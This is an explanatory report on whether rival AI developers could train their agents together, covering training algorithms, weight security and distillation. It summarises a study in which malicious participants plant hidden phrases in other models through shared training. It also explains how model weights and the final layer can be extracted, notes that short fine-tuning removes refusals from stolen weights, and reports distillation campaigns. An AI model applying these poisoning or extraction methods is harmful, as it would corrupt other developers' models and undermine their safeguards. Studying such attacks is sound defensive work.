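# Obstacles to joint multi-agent training across rival AI developers

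## Why rival developers might train agents together

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Most of today's agents are language models with tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. Competing companies train their agents separately, and customers then use them in settings where they meet other companies' agents. Joint multi-agent training is a proposal to bring these encounters into training. Rival developers would let their agents practise together and adjust each agent based on the results. Secrecy, cryptography, competition law and commercial interest all affect whether that could happen. How much joint training matters depends on how well agents cooperate with partners they have never practised with.

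Commerce is the easiest place to picture agents from rival developers meeting. Choudary's *Agents* (2026) describes two consumer agents, Muse and Instinct, that search for and evaluate offers and will eventually transact for their users. For sellers, Anthropic's *Building Commerce Agents with Claude* shows engineering teams how to get a commerce agent running in days. Agents are already negotiating supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

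Agents trained separately can miss a sale that would suit both sides, even when each acts as it was trained to. Suppose a seller and a buyer use agents from different developers. The seller's agent practised in a setting where opening prices were always inflated and the parties met somewhere in the middle. The buyer's agent practised where an opening price was close to final, so it walks away from any first figure well above its limit. The seller would take $60 and the buyer would pay $70, but the seller's agent opens at $100 and the buyer's agent leaves.

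Two coding agents working on one codebase can fail less visibly. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao et al., 2026) studies programmers who each give a separate request to their own agent. In one example, an agent writes a lookup function that returns a list, while the other writes code that calls the function and expects a dictionary, a table of labelled entries. The two edits merge cleanly, but the program then breaks. Letting the agents message each other recovered only a small part of the lost performance. Both agents in each pair ran on the same model, so the trouble came from separate instructions and separate workspaces. Different habits could be a further source of trouble between agents from different developers.

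### How an agent gets its habits

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The weights determine the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the agent a task, records one complete run (a "rollout"), and scores it, for instance by running tests on the code the agent wrote. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actions in high-scoring rollouts more likely. After many rounds, the agent has habits that earned reward with the partners it trained with.

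An agent's most convenient training partner is often a copy of itself. Training an agent with its copies, as partners or opponents, is called self-play, and it produced AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a policy that no copy can exploit is hard for anyone to exploit. Cooperation offers no such guarantee because it often depends on conventions, which are arbitrary but shared ways of acting or signalling that work only if all parties follow them.

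Let J(A, B) be the average score when an agent with policy A works with an agent with policy B on a task with a shared goal. One company uses self-play to find a policy A that maximizes J(A, A), while its rival looks for a policy B that maximizes J(B, B). Customers who use the two agents together get J(A, B), which neither company tried to raise.

In a simple driving game, two cars approach each other and each picks a side of the road. They score 1 if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always picks left earns a perfect score in self-play, as does one that always picks right. If each company's training run settles on a side by chance, half of all cross-company pairs crash. With ten equally good conventions instead of two, nine in ten pairs would fail. Training the agents together directly raises their joint score, J(A, B), and they would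 settle on the same side in the process.

Individual laboratories routinely train their own agents together. OpenAI's *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate* describes an algorithm, MADDPG, that trains several agents at once. During training, a central component evaluates each agent's actions using information about what the others see and do. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. In one simulated chase, four red agents learned to gang up on one of two green agents. The green agents learned to split up, so that one could head for the water while the other drew the red agents away. Each team needed the other's behaviour to learn these tactics. OpenAI owned every agent, so it could use all their observations and actions in training without revealing anything to a rival.

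### What counts as joint training

From here on, joint training means updating the agents of two or more developers on rollouts in which those agents act together. Each company keeps a separate agent with separate weights. Training one company's agent with a rival's frozen agent may be useful, but it is not joint training, because the two agents cannot work out a convention together.

Joint training can be confused with several more familiar kinds of collaboration. Merging combines the models' weights, or the companies' whole projects, into one system, so there are no longer two agents to coordinate. Sharing data lets each developer train on the same recordings, but a recording cannot react when the agent in training tries something new. Testing a rival's model shows how it behaves without changing its weights, though its owner may act on the findings later.

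Joint training is probably most easily confused with a common message format, which also involves agents from different companies. Agent2Agent, a protocol Google introduced in 2025, provides such a format. It lets one agent find another, hand over a task and read the reply. The buyer's agent in the example above could parse the $100 offer, but it had no experience of what such an offer tends to mean when it comes from that seller's agent, and a message format does not provide that experience.

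### The question since 2020

In 2020, Jesse Clifton, a researcher on conflict and cooperation between AI systems, asked an online forum how people expected developers to train AI systems to deal with one another in a "multipolar" future, in which actors with different goals control different systems. Clifton suggested that labs might train their agents against copies of themselves, against copies of other labs' agents (perhaps with private information masked), or against a population of counterparts engineered to have chosen properties. Labs might also train all the agents simultaneously in a simulator open to every developer, which is the only one of these options that counts as joint training in the sense above.

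One respondent thought it unlikely that labs would exchange copies of their agents. By the time agents were that powerful, labs would be guarding their code closely and would distrust such a proposal simply because it came from a rival. The respondent also expected continual learning on the job to replace training before deployment, so that systems would in effect learn from each other in use. The objection in a follow-up was that agents rarely meet the situations with the highest stakes, so they would get little practice at them. The people overseeing several systems could instead fine-tune them (train them further) together in simulations of such encounters, even after release. The respondent agreed that this was possible but doubted it would happen without special effort.

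Another participant expected powerful agents to learn largely from real-world data, as trading algorithms and social media feeds do, with other companies' agents as part of the environment. The reply was that a new system has produced little data for anyone to learn from, and that the data soon goes out of date because systems improve quickly. Developers may also prefer, for strategic reasons, that their agents be less predictable.

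The forecast about secrecy has held so far. As of December 2026, no rival frontier developers are publicly known to have trained agents together.

Torges wrote *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing worst-case outcomes from AI. The article mainly concerns catastrophic bargaining failure, where each side ends up much worse off than under some agreement it could have had. Developers can try to avoid this by building either separate but compatible systems or one joint system. Torges favours the joint system on altruistic grounds, because it removes the need for bargaining between systems, but suspects that the cost of running a combined organisation will push developers towards compatible systems.

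Rival developers might train their agents together, despite the work involved, to make them compatible. Torges explains that two companies cannot just agree on the rule their agents will use to judge an offer, because with current methods that rule exists only implicitly in the policy that training produces. They can agree on things that shape the policy, such as the reward structure and the learning environment. The remedies Torges lists include "interlab" training environments or tournaments, where systems from different developers interact during training or before release. Torges also considers requiring each new system to pass tests against existing ones. That might produce compatibility by making later systems adapt to earlier ones, but it would also give each developer a reason to release its systems early.

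### What joint practice could add

The basic argument for joint training is that it would prepare agents for the counterparts they will meet in use. Torges reasons that an agent will tend to do well with counterparts like the ones it trained with, because failure to reach agreement usually lowers its reward during training. If developers train their agents separately, those agents may later meet counterparts unlike the ones they trained with.

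Torges offers a human parallel, the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the split, with rejection leaving both with nothing. Average offers by Western university students usually fell between 42% and 48% of the sum, whereas averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies that had people from different cultures play one another found less cooperation than within a culture. Torges rightly calls this weak evidence, since distrust of strangers would produce the same result even if the players' learned rules didn't clash.

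Robotics offers a more direct comparison. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) argue that autonomous machines are brittle in shared spaces because their training ignores other actors or treats them as noise. They trained racing drones together, so the drones had to handle the air disturbed by other aircraft as well as the course. They present this kind of training as essential to safety in the real world. The result supports training agents together, but it does not show whether some of those agents must come from a rival developer.

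For language-model agents, the evidence is more suggestive than direct. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) found that pairs of coding agents did worse than one agent doing both jobs, but in some successful runs the agents divided up files or line ranges unprompted. Khatua and colleagues expect multi-agent training to reinforce these rare behaviours. They also hypothesise that agents may struggle to trust their partners because developers train models to want evidence and to resist claims they cannot check. That default is sensible with users who may be trying to mislead them, but a coding agent whose partner works in a separate copy of the code has to rely on such claims all the time.

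Each company currently decides for itself how far its agents should trust the other side in a negotiation. According to the Financial Times, as relayed in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), Anthropic is working out "negotiation norms" for its models, including how wary they should be of an AI counterpart, and wants them to be sceptical without being paranoid. The right amount of wariness depends on how the counterpart behaves. Practice against copies of itself is a poor guide for an agent, because the copies are exactly as honest as it is.

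### Whether anyone needs it

There is good reason to doubt that joint training is necessary, because language models, unlike drones or cars in a toy problem, already share many human conventions. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents for 69 employees haggled in ordinary language, with no preset protocol, and struck 186 deals over real belongings worth just over $4,000 in total. In Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about what their owners liked to read. However, every agent in both markets was a Claude model, so the experiments show that bargaining in plain language can work, but not that it works between agents from different developers.

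A developer might also get most of the benefit alone, by training its agents against a diverse pool of other agents. VentureBeat reports Google research in which agents learned to cooperate this way. They did better when they had no information about their adversaries and had to adapt by trial and error. A company can fill such a pool with its own older models, scripted characters and any open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is close to the engineered population on Clifton's list, and it doesn't require a rival's consent. But the training may not help if a competitor's closed agent does something that nothing in the pool does.

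Some coordination problems need better organisation rather than new training. The protocol in *AECP* (2026), for example, checks coding agents' work against their recorded commitments. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compared older and newer designs for large groups of coding agents at the software company Cursor and found that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost. But Cursor ran the whole group and could impose any structure, whereas two rivals would have to agree on one. Mediratta and colleagues also found that better organisation helped, since much of the loss disappeared when the second agent waited for the first to finish, though they note that taking turns becomes hopeless with hundreds of agents.

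Compatibility could also develop without planning. Torges imagines labs releasing systems that interact badly, then separately adjusting them until later versions work well together. This requires slow enough progress and failures mild enough to learn from. Similar training methods might also produce similar agents, but Torges warns that even the same procedure can lead to incompatible rules because of random initial differences.

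Joint training makes agents better at working with the partners they train with, but not necessarily with others. Two companies' agents might settle on a convention that leaves a third company's agent worse off. Training every pair separately would mean 45 pairs for ten developers, and each new release would put nine of those pairs out of date. A simulator open to all ten would avoid this pairwise training, but every developer would have to join and keep participating.

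The dispute is about how much better two companies' agents would perform after training together than after training separately, each with the most varied partners its developer could find. No frontier developer has published a measurement of this difference. If it is small, rivals have little reason to take on the trouble and risk of a joint run. If it is large, and largest in the rare encounters where failure does the most harm, developers will not see it in ordinary use until one of those encounters goes wrong.

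## What passes between companies in a joint training run

How much a company risks in a joint run depends on what it has to share with its rival. The companies need to exchange only the messages their agents write to each other and a score for how well the pair did, so neither has to give up its model's weights.

### One training step

In the earlier example, one coding agent writes a lookup function and the other writes the code that calls it. Suppose the agents belong to different companies, A and B. A task server picks a programming problem and sends each agent its own instructions. The agents write their code and may exchange messages about it. A grading program then combines the two pieces and runs tests. The pair earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

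Some problems are easier than others, so the algorithm compares each reward with what the pair usually earns on the same problem. The agents attempt each problem several times, and the algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the average. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, subtracts the mean from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a formula that Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set out in *Dr. MAS*. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, -1, -1 and +1.

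Each company can now update its own model. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give every possible next token a probability. Company A takes the tokens its agent wrote and adjusts the weights so that those from the first and fourth attempts become more likely and those from the other two less likely. Company B does the same with its own agent's tokens, and neither company needs to see the other's weights. If all four attempts had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the computing time would be wasted, so the companies need problems on which the two agents sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

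### MAGRPO

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended GRPO to teams of agents that share one reward. They named the result MAGRPO, for Multi-Agent GRPO. For a group of G rollouts of the same task, the advantage of rollout g is

Adv(g) = R(g) − [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(G)] / G

where R(g) is the total reward from the current turn to the end of the rollout. Training then adjusts the weights of agent i to increase

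Lᵢ = (1/G) × Σ Adv(g) × log πᵢ(aᵢ(g) | hᵢ(g))

with the sum running over all G rollouts. The last term is the logarithm of the probability that agent i's policy gives to the response it wrote, aᵢ(g), after everything it had read and written up to then, hᵢ(g). MAGRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so the four rewards above would give advantages of +0.5 and -0.5 rather than +1 and -1. In this example, the difference changes the size of the update but not its direction.

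The formula also explains why the companies can update separately. Each agent chooses its response from its own history, so the probability of the joint response is a product, which *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) writes in the same way:

π(a₁, a₂ | h₁, h₂) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and each company's weights appear in only one of the two terms. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore classifies MAGRPO's update as a decentralized policy gradient. But the history hᵢ includes any messages the partner sent, so those messages have to pass between the companies.

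Liu and colleagues used MAGRPO to jointly train two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small coding model. One copy wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main function, and they could not message each other. On problems chosen because they divide well, code from untrained pairs working in parallel passed 40.1% of the tests. Joint training raised this to 71.2%, or 75.0% when the agents had a second turn with error reports. A single trained model of roughly the same total size passed 66.7%. On the standard HumanEval problems, many of which do not divide sensibly, the trained pair did about as well as the single model.

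The main agent had to guess what the helper function would do, so some of the gain probably came from a convention the two agents developed in training. Scores for writing rose even more, from 23.2% to 94.5% on summaries of Reddit posts. That result is weaker evidence, because the reward measured features like relative length and the number of linking words, and agents can score well on these without writing better. In all these experiments, both agents started from the same model.

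### Four ways to divide the work

Companies could organise a joint run in several ways, which differ mainly in how much each has to reveal.

| Design | What crosses the company boundary | Whose agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Single host | Model weights, to whoever runs the training | Both |
| Central critic | Both agents' observations and actions, plus rewards | Both |
| Separate updates | Messages and rewards | Both |
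| Frozen partner | Messages, through an ordinary interface | One company's only |

With a single host, one party holds both models. This arrangement is usual in research because it is the easiest to run. Feng and colleagues' software, for example, trains several different models on one pool of processors and moves idle models out of memory to make room. But the host, whether one of the rivals or a third party they both trust, can copy or alter any weights it holds.

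A central critic lets the companies keep their weights private. A critic is an extra model, used only in training, that estimates how much reward the team can expect from a given point in a rollout. The algorithm scores an action by comparing what followed with this estimate. The critic is more useful when its input is more complete, which is awkward between rivals. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) describes a critic that receives the full transcript, tool logs and unfinished work. In a run between two companies, those logs could contain private instructions, search results and code that neither agent would send to its partner.

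The extra information may not be worth revealing. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proved that a central critic does not necessarily improve cooperation and can make updates noisier. With language models, the benefit seems to depend on the task. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (2026) compares a central critic with separate critics and with methods like MAGRPO that use no critic. According to the paper's conference slides, the three did about equally well on short tasks with frequent rewards, but the central critic did better on longer tasks and tasks with sparse rewards.

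In a negotiation, a critic could predict results more accurately if it received the partner's private information. Suppose the buyer's private limit is sometimes below the lowest price the seller can accept, which makes a deal impossible. A critic that receives only the seller's observations still predicts an average result, so training penalizes the seller's agent for whatever it said. If the critic also receives the buyer's limit, it predicts no deal, and training does not penalize the agent.

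*Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang et al., 2026) works out when it helps to give the critic the partner's history. Let V be the reward the team can expect at some point in a rollout and Q the reward it can expect after a particular action, both given the partner's history. If the critic is exact and the method of estimating Q stays the same, the history reduces noise when the correlation between Q and V across possible partner histories exceeds σ(V) / 2σ(Q), where σ is the standard deviation. Without the history, the estimates are still right on average. In the paper's experiments, critics with the history matched or beat those without it, and often needed less practice. The partners had fixed policies, so the result applies most directly to training with a frozen partner, but it suggests that if companies kept observations private, they would mostly just need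 more rollouts.

Updating each model separately avoids that disclosure. Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) built something close to this design at the Chinese company Ant Group and described it in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*. One agent planned how to answer a research question and handed searches to a second agent, whose model ran on a separate server. The planner's server wrote its rewards to a shared database, and the searcher's server used them to train its own model. No gradients (the calculated directions in which to change the weights) passed between servers. The work shows that the arrangement is technically feasible, but it did not test whether rivals could trust it, because one company ran everything and both agents started from the same Qwen model.

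In the frozen-partner design, which falls short of joint training, a company trains its agent against a rival's released model, much as a customer would use it. Hong and colleagues froze the searcher while the planner kept learning, and compared this with training both agents. Training both gave better results on all three benchmarks. Some of that advantage may have come from the searcher getting better at searching rather than from the two agents adapting to each other, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

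Even designs that keep weights private can pass a great deal of text between companies. An illustrative run of 1,000 steps, with 64 tasks per step and 8 rollouts per task, produces 512,000 rollouts. If each agent sends its partner 5,000 tokens per rollout, each company receives 2.56 billion tokens of its rival's output, enough to make copying a serious concern.

### Learning from another model's answers

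Companies could also pool rollouts in which their agents work alone. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, using open-weight models of different sizes and from different developers. Each model worked on the same mathematics problems independently, a program checked the answers, and every model then trained on the others' attempts as well as its own.

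Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base and Meta's Llama3.2-3B-Instruct did worse when they shared rollouts without any correction than when each trained alone on twice as many of its own rollouts. Their average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 52.6% and 29.4% with sharing, compared with 57.5% and 33.4% alone. A weaker model's average score is too low a standard for judging a stronger model's answers, and text that one model is likely to produce may be very unlikely from another.

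Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, HACPO, corrects for both problems. It adjusts the average reward for each model's ability, gives more weight to attempts from stronger models, and limits the influence of text that the learning model would be unlikely to write. With HACPO, the same pair reached 59.7% and 39.0%. Across the six models in the main experiments, HACPO beat solo training with doubled rollouts by an average of 3.6 percentage points, using half as many rollouts. Small Qwen, Llama and Google Gemma models trained together gained 1.6 to 1.9 points over solo training with tripled rollouts.

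Both models benefited. In one pairing, the smaller model succeeded more often than the larger one on 8.4% of problems, so it could supply useful attempts that the larger model lacked. The smaller model averaged 49.3% when both models learned and 45.2% when the larger model was frozen. But these figures measure mathematical skill, and the models never worked on a problem together, so HACPO offers no evidence that they became better at collaborating.

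HACPO would also require rivals to reveal more than they would by only exchanging messages. It judges how unusual a piece of text is by dividing the learning model's probability of writing it by the probability under the model that wrote it. A company would therefore have to share its model's full attempts, or rollouts, and their probabilities. *Sharing is Caring* (2025) describes a looser scheme in which participants share rollouts as ordinary data and each decides which ones to train on. Federated learning, by contrast, pools updates to a common model.

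### Keeping two moving systems in step

In a joint run, each agent learns from a partner that is also changing. The seller's agent might learn to open at $80 because the buyer's agent tolerates that price, while the buyer's agent is learning to walk away from anything above $75. Liu and colleagues note that when agents learn independently in this way, their policies are not guaranteed to converge. The slides for *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* attribute the weaker results of separate critics on harder tasks to the same problem.

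Old rollouts make the problem worse, because an agent trained on them learns to work with an outdated version of its partner. Hong and colleagues found that training went better when they kept the two agents' rollouts aligned and close to the current policies. Because the planner called the searcher a different number of times in each rollout, the researchers duplicated or dropped searches at random until each rollout supplied eight.

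Two companies would need a common schedule to keep their data this fresh. A rollout can't finish until both agents have acted, and the next batch should wait until both models have updated. Training therefore runs at the slower company's speed, and a fault at either company leaves the other's processors idle. Hong and colleagues used two clusters of 32 processors for a 30-billion-parameter model. A frontier developer would have to reserve far more processors, at times that suit its competitor.

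### Deciding which agent earned the reward

A shared reward does not show which agent caused a success or failure. If the lookup function is correct but the calling code is broken, the tests fail and training makes both agents' work less likely. Such errors tend to average out over many rollouts, but that takes computing time. Hong and colleagues instead gave the searcher a mixed reward: 10% for using the right format, 40% for the planner's final answer and 50% for another model's assessment of the search itself. They found that too much weight on the final answer punished good searches for the planner's mistakes, and too much weight on the assessment rewarded searches that did not help.

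More elaborate methods try to measure each agent's contribution. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists one that uses Shapley values, which average how much the result changes when an agent joins each possible team. Between rivals, such estimates could lead to commercial disputes, since they amount to a continuing judgment of whose product is at fault.

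Agents with different roles also need different standards. Suppose a pair of agents succeeds in 90% of rollouts, and one of them is a specialist that takes part only in the hard ones, of which it helps to complete half. The common average of 0.9 is a poor yardstick for the specialist. Feng and colleagues showed that the expected squared size of an agent's update grows roughly in proportion to

[σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²] / σ²

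where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards, and μₖ and σₖ are those for the rollouts in which agent k acts. For the specialist, this comes to (0.25 + 0.16) / 0.09, or about 4.6, compared with 1 if it had its own average. Updates that large can destabilise training. Giving each agent its own average largely removed the spikes and improved average accuracy by 5.6% on mathematics and 15.2% on search tasks. The remedy suits rivals well, because each company can calculate its own agent's average without any help from the other.

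Another difficulty in long exchanges is that agents that start from the same task can face quite different prompts a few turns later, but ordinary GRPO still compares their rewards as if the situations were alike (*MAS-OPD*, 2026). The algorithm in *Stronger-MAS* (2025) groups responses by agent and turn before comparing them. It reached 96.0–99.5% accuracy on planning tasks, against 14–47% for a single-agent baseline, but that result reflects the whole method, not just the grouping.

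### Formats and hidden reasoning

Different models divide text into tokens differently, but this is a minor obstacle. Agents can exchange ordinary text, which each model tokenizes for itself. Even HACPO, which trains a model on another's text, only has to convert that text into the model's own tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen and Llama token counts for the same reasoning, about 700 tokens on average, differed by only 4%.

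Harnesses are probably harder to reconcile. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, runs its tools and manages its memory. One company's agent might edit files directly while the other's submits a list of changes. Hong and colleagues used the first stage of training to teach their agents the required answer format on simple questions, and gave no reward for badly formatted answers, even correct ones. Rivals would have to agree on such a format and then check that training with it carries over to the harnesses their customers use.

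Many commercial developers hide the reasoning that their models write before answering. If each company updates its own model separately, it can train its agent's private reasoning along with the visible message and share only the message with its partner. If both companies withheld reasoning, a central critic would be somewhat less useful, and HACPO would lose much of the text it learns from. Engineers would also find failures harder to diagnose because they couldn't read the other company's reasoning.

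### Agreeing on the reward and trusting the partner

MAGRPO needs one reward that both companies accept. For code, they can agree on a set of tests, though they might still argue about speed or style. Agreeing on a reward for a sale is harder, because a higher price is better for the seller and worse for the buyer. The companies could reward any completed deal, but an agent trained only to close deals may concede too much. If each company rewards its own side instead, the agents no longer share a goal, and MAGRPO's formula doesn't apply without changes. The companies would also have to decide who runs the grader, since whoever controls the rewards can influence both agents.

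A partner could also use the run to corrupt the other companies' models. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied groups of models that train on one another's answers and found that a malicious participant could plant unwanted behaviour in the others while its answers still earned full reward. In one test, with a quarter of the participants malicious, a planted phrase appeared in nearly all of the honest models' answers after about 40 training rounds. The attack works because GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an answer, so it reinforces the unwanted parts along with the correct ones.

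One defence checks whether the model that supposedly wrote an answer would have been likely to write it. This works when every participant has the same model, but rival companies would each need a copy of the other's model. Using a separate model as a judge completely stopped some attacks, but not an attack that taught models to write needlessly long answers.

Separate updates block this route because each company trains only on its own agent's tokens, but a partner can still influence which of those tokens earn a reward. If the buyer's agent accepts only after a steep discount, and the seller's reward depends on making a sale, the seller's agent will learn to give steep discounts. The seller's company would see the agent's rewards rise throughout the run, so to notice the problem it would have to test the updated agent with other buyers before releasing it.

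## Secrecy of model weights and copying through outputs

A company that joins a training run with a single host hands over its model's weights. The other designs let it keep the weights to itself, but its rival still receives a lot of text from the company's model. Developers today keep the weights of their best models secret but sell the text those models write to almost anyone who accepts their terms.

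### What a copy of the weights is worth

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model without paying its developer or being monitored. They can also train it further, and a short round of training is often enough to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. A rival developer could also have its own agent practice against the copy. In the price negotiation described earlier, the company behind the buyer's agent could run thousands of private negotiations against a copy of the seller's agent and learn the lowest price it tends to accept.

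Copying a model costs far less than training one. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold each year since 2016 and would exceed $1 billion by 2027. At one byte per weight, a model with two trillion weights is a two-terabyte file, which fits on a portable hard drive. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could carry it out of a data centre in about four and a half hours.

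*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published by the research organisation RAND, introduced the scale that most developers and security specialists now use to discuss this risk. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop. The report also identifies 38 distinct ways that attackers of different strengths might steal weights, according to a summary of the same title by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

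| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person for days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person for weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experts for months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people for a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | A top state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years, $1 billion |

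Developers have moved only part of the way up this scale. The FAR.AI talk *Security* reports that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expects companies to confine them to data centres. Anthropic reported over 100 security controls when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including sign-off by two people for sensitive access and a cap on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The cap slows theft because weight files are large. Copying out two terabytes at one megabyte per second would take 23 days. Anthropic meant these controls to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not the most capable states. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year recommended RAND's levels, up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research.

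Security Level 5 (SL5) has not yet been built. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains the first version of a detailed standard for it, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to achieve it.

In a single-host run, weights are only as secure as the host. If a company works at SL4 and the host at SL2, a thief would target the host. The company's staff could also no longer watch for insider threats, because the people with access would work for the host. Hardware that keeps weights encrypted from the host might reduce this risk. Without it, a frontier developer has little reason to accept the risk when the two agents can train by exchanging messages instead of sharing a host.

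### Learning from a rival's text

Messages are also a risk, because a developer can train one model to imitate another using only the other model's text. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes this process, distillation, as a student model acquiring the capabilities of a stronger teacher by training on its outputs. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

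To distil a rival's model, a developer first collects prompts that call on the skill it wants. It sends each prompt x to the teacher, saves the reply y, and discards bad replies, such as code that fails its tests. It then adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L(text) = − Σₜ log p_S(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is token number t of the reply and p_S is the probability the student gives it after the prompt and everything before it in the reply. The loss is large when the teacher's words would surprise the student, so reducing it makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

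A stronger form uses the teacher's probabilities for every token it might have written. With p_T for the teacher's probabilities and v running over all possible tokens, the student minimises

L(prob) = Σₜ Σᵥ p_T(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) × log [ p_T(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / p_S(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

Suppose the next word could be "returns", "gives" or "yields", and the teacher's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A saved reply contains only one of these words, so a student would need many replies to the same prompt to estimate the three probabilities. A student with access to the probabilities gets all three from one query. If its own probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, its loss is about 0.40 (using natural logarithms), and the loss reaches zero only when the two sets match. The amount a single query reveals is one reason commercial services tend to restrict access to token probabilities. HACPO, the method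 of pooling solo rollouts, falls between the two forms because it uses only the probabilities of the tokens a model wrote.

A teacher model can also help train another model by grading its answers. A developer can have a rival's model score its own model's answers, then use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning without copying any text. A joint run could expose a model's judgement to rivals in this way if that model acted as the grader.

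Estimates of how much text is needed to copy a model vary widely. *DistillGuard* (2026), which evaluates defences against distillation, says that replicating a model's capabilities can take as little as a few thousand queries and tens of dollars, and cites early imitations such as Stanford's Alpaca. That figure is probably too low for a frontier model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that models like Alpaca imitated their teacher's style but closed little of the gap in ability on tasks their training data didn't cover. A developer needs much less text to copy one specific skill than to copy the whole model, and a joint run would concentrate on specific skills.

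### Recovering the weights themselves

Distillation produces a new model that behaves somewhat like the old one. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) instead recovered some of a model's actual weights through its ordinary interface.

At its last step, a language model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a large matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but every set of scores comes from only h numbers, so all the sets lie in a space of h dimensions. Carlini and colleagues reconstructed more than h sets of scores from the probabilities the service returned, then used linear algebra to find h. The same calculation gave them the final matrix, up to an unknown transformation of its h columns.

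"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the final projection matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. The attack also showed that the models' hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. The paper estimates that recovering the same matrix from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

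The method recovers only one layer, not the many layers before it. It also needs token probabilities and some control over them, which two agents exchanging plain text don't have. In a joint run with separate updates, a company should therefore worry much more about distillation than about extraction.

### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic gave the most detailed public figures on distillation in two reports. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: over 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. All three sought skills in reasoning, tool use or coding, and DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it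 within 24 hours.

That month, OpenAI also told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, and Google described attempts to extract capabilities from Gemini, according to Just Security.

By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* attributed the following campaigns to five companies "with high confidence".

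| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Accounts | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools | Reasoning, agentic tasks, software engineering |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period | Reasoning, with a separate effort on cybersecurity |
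| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Coding sessions and conversations |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek silently forwarded their customers' questions to Claude, returned its answers as their own models' work, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

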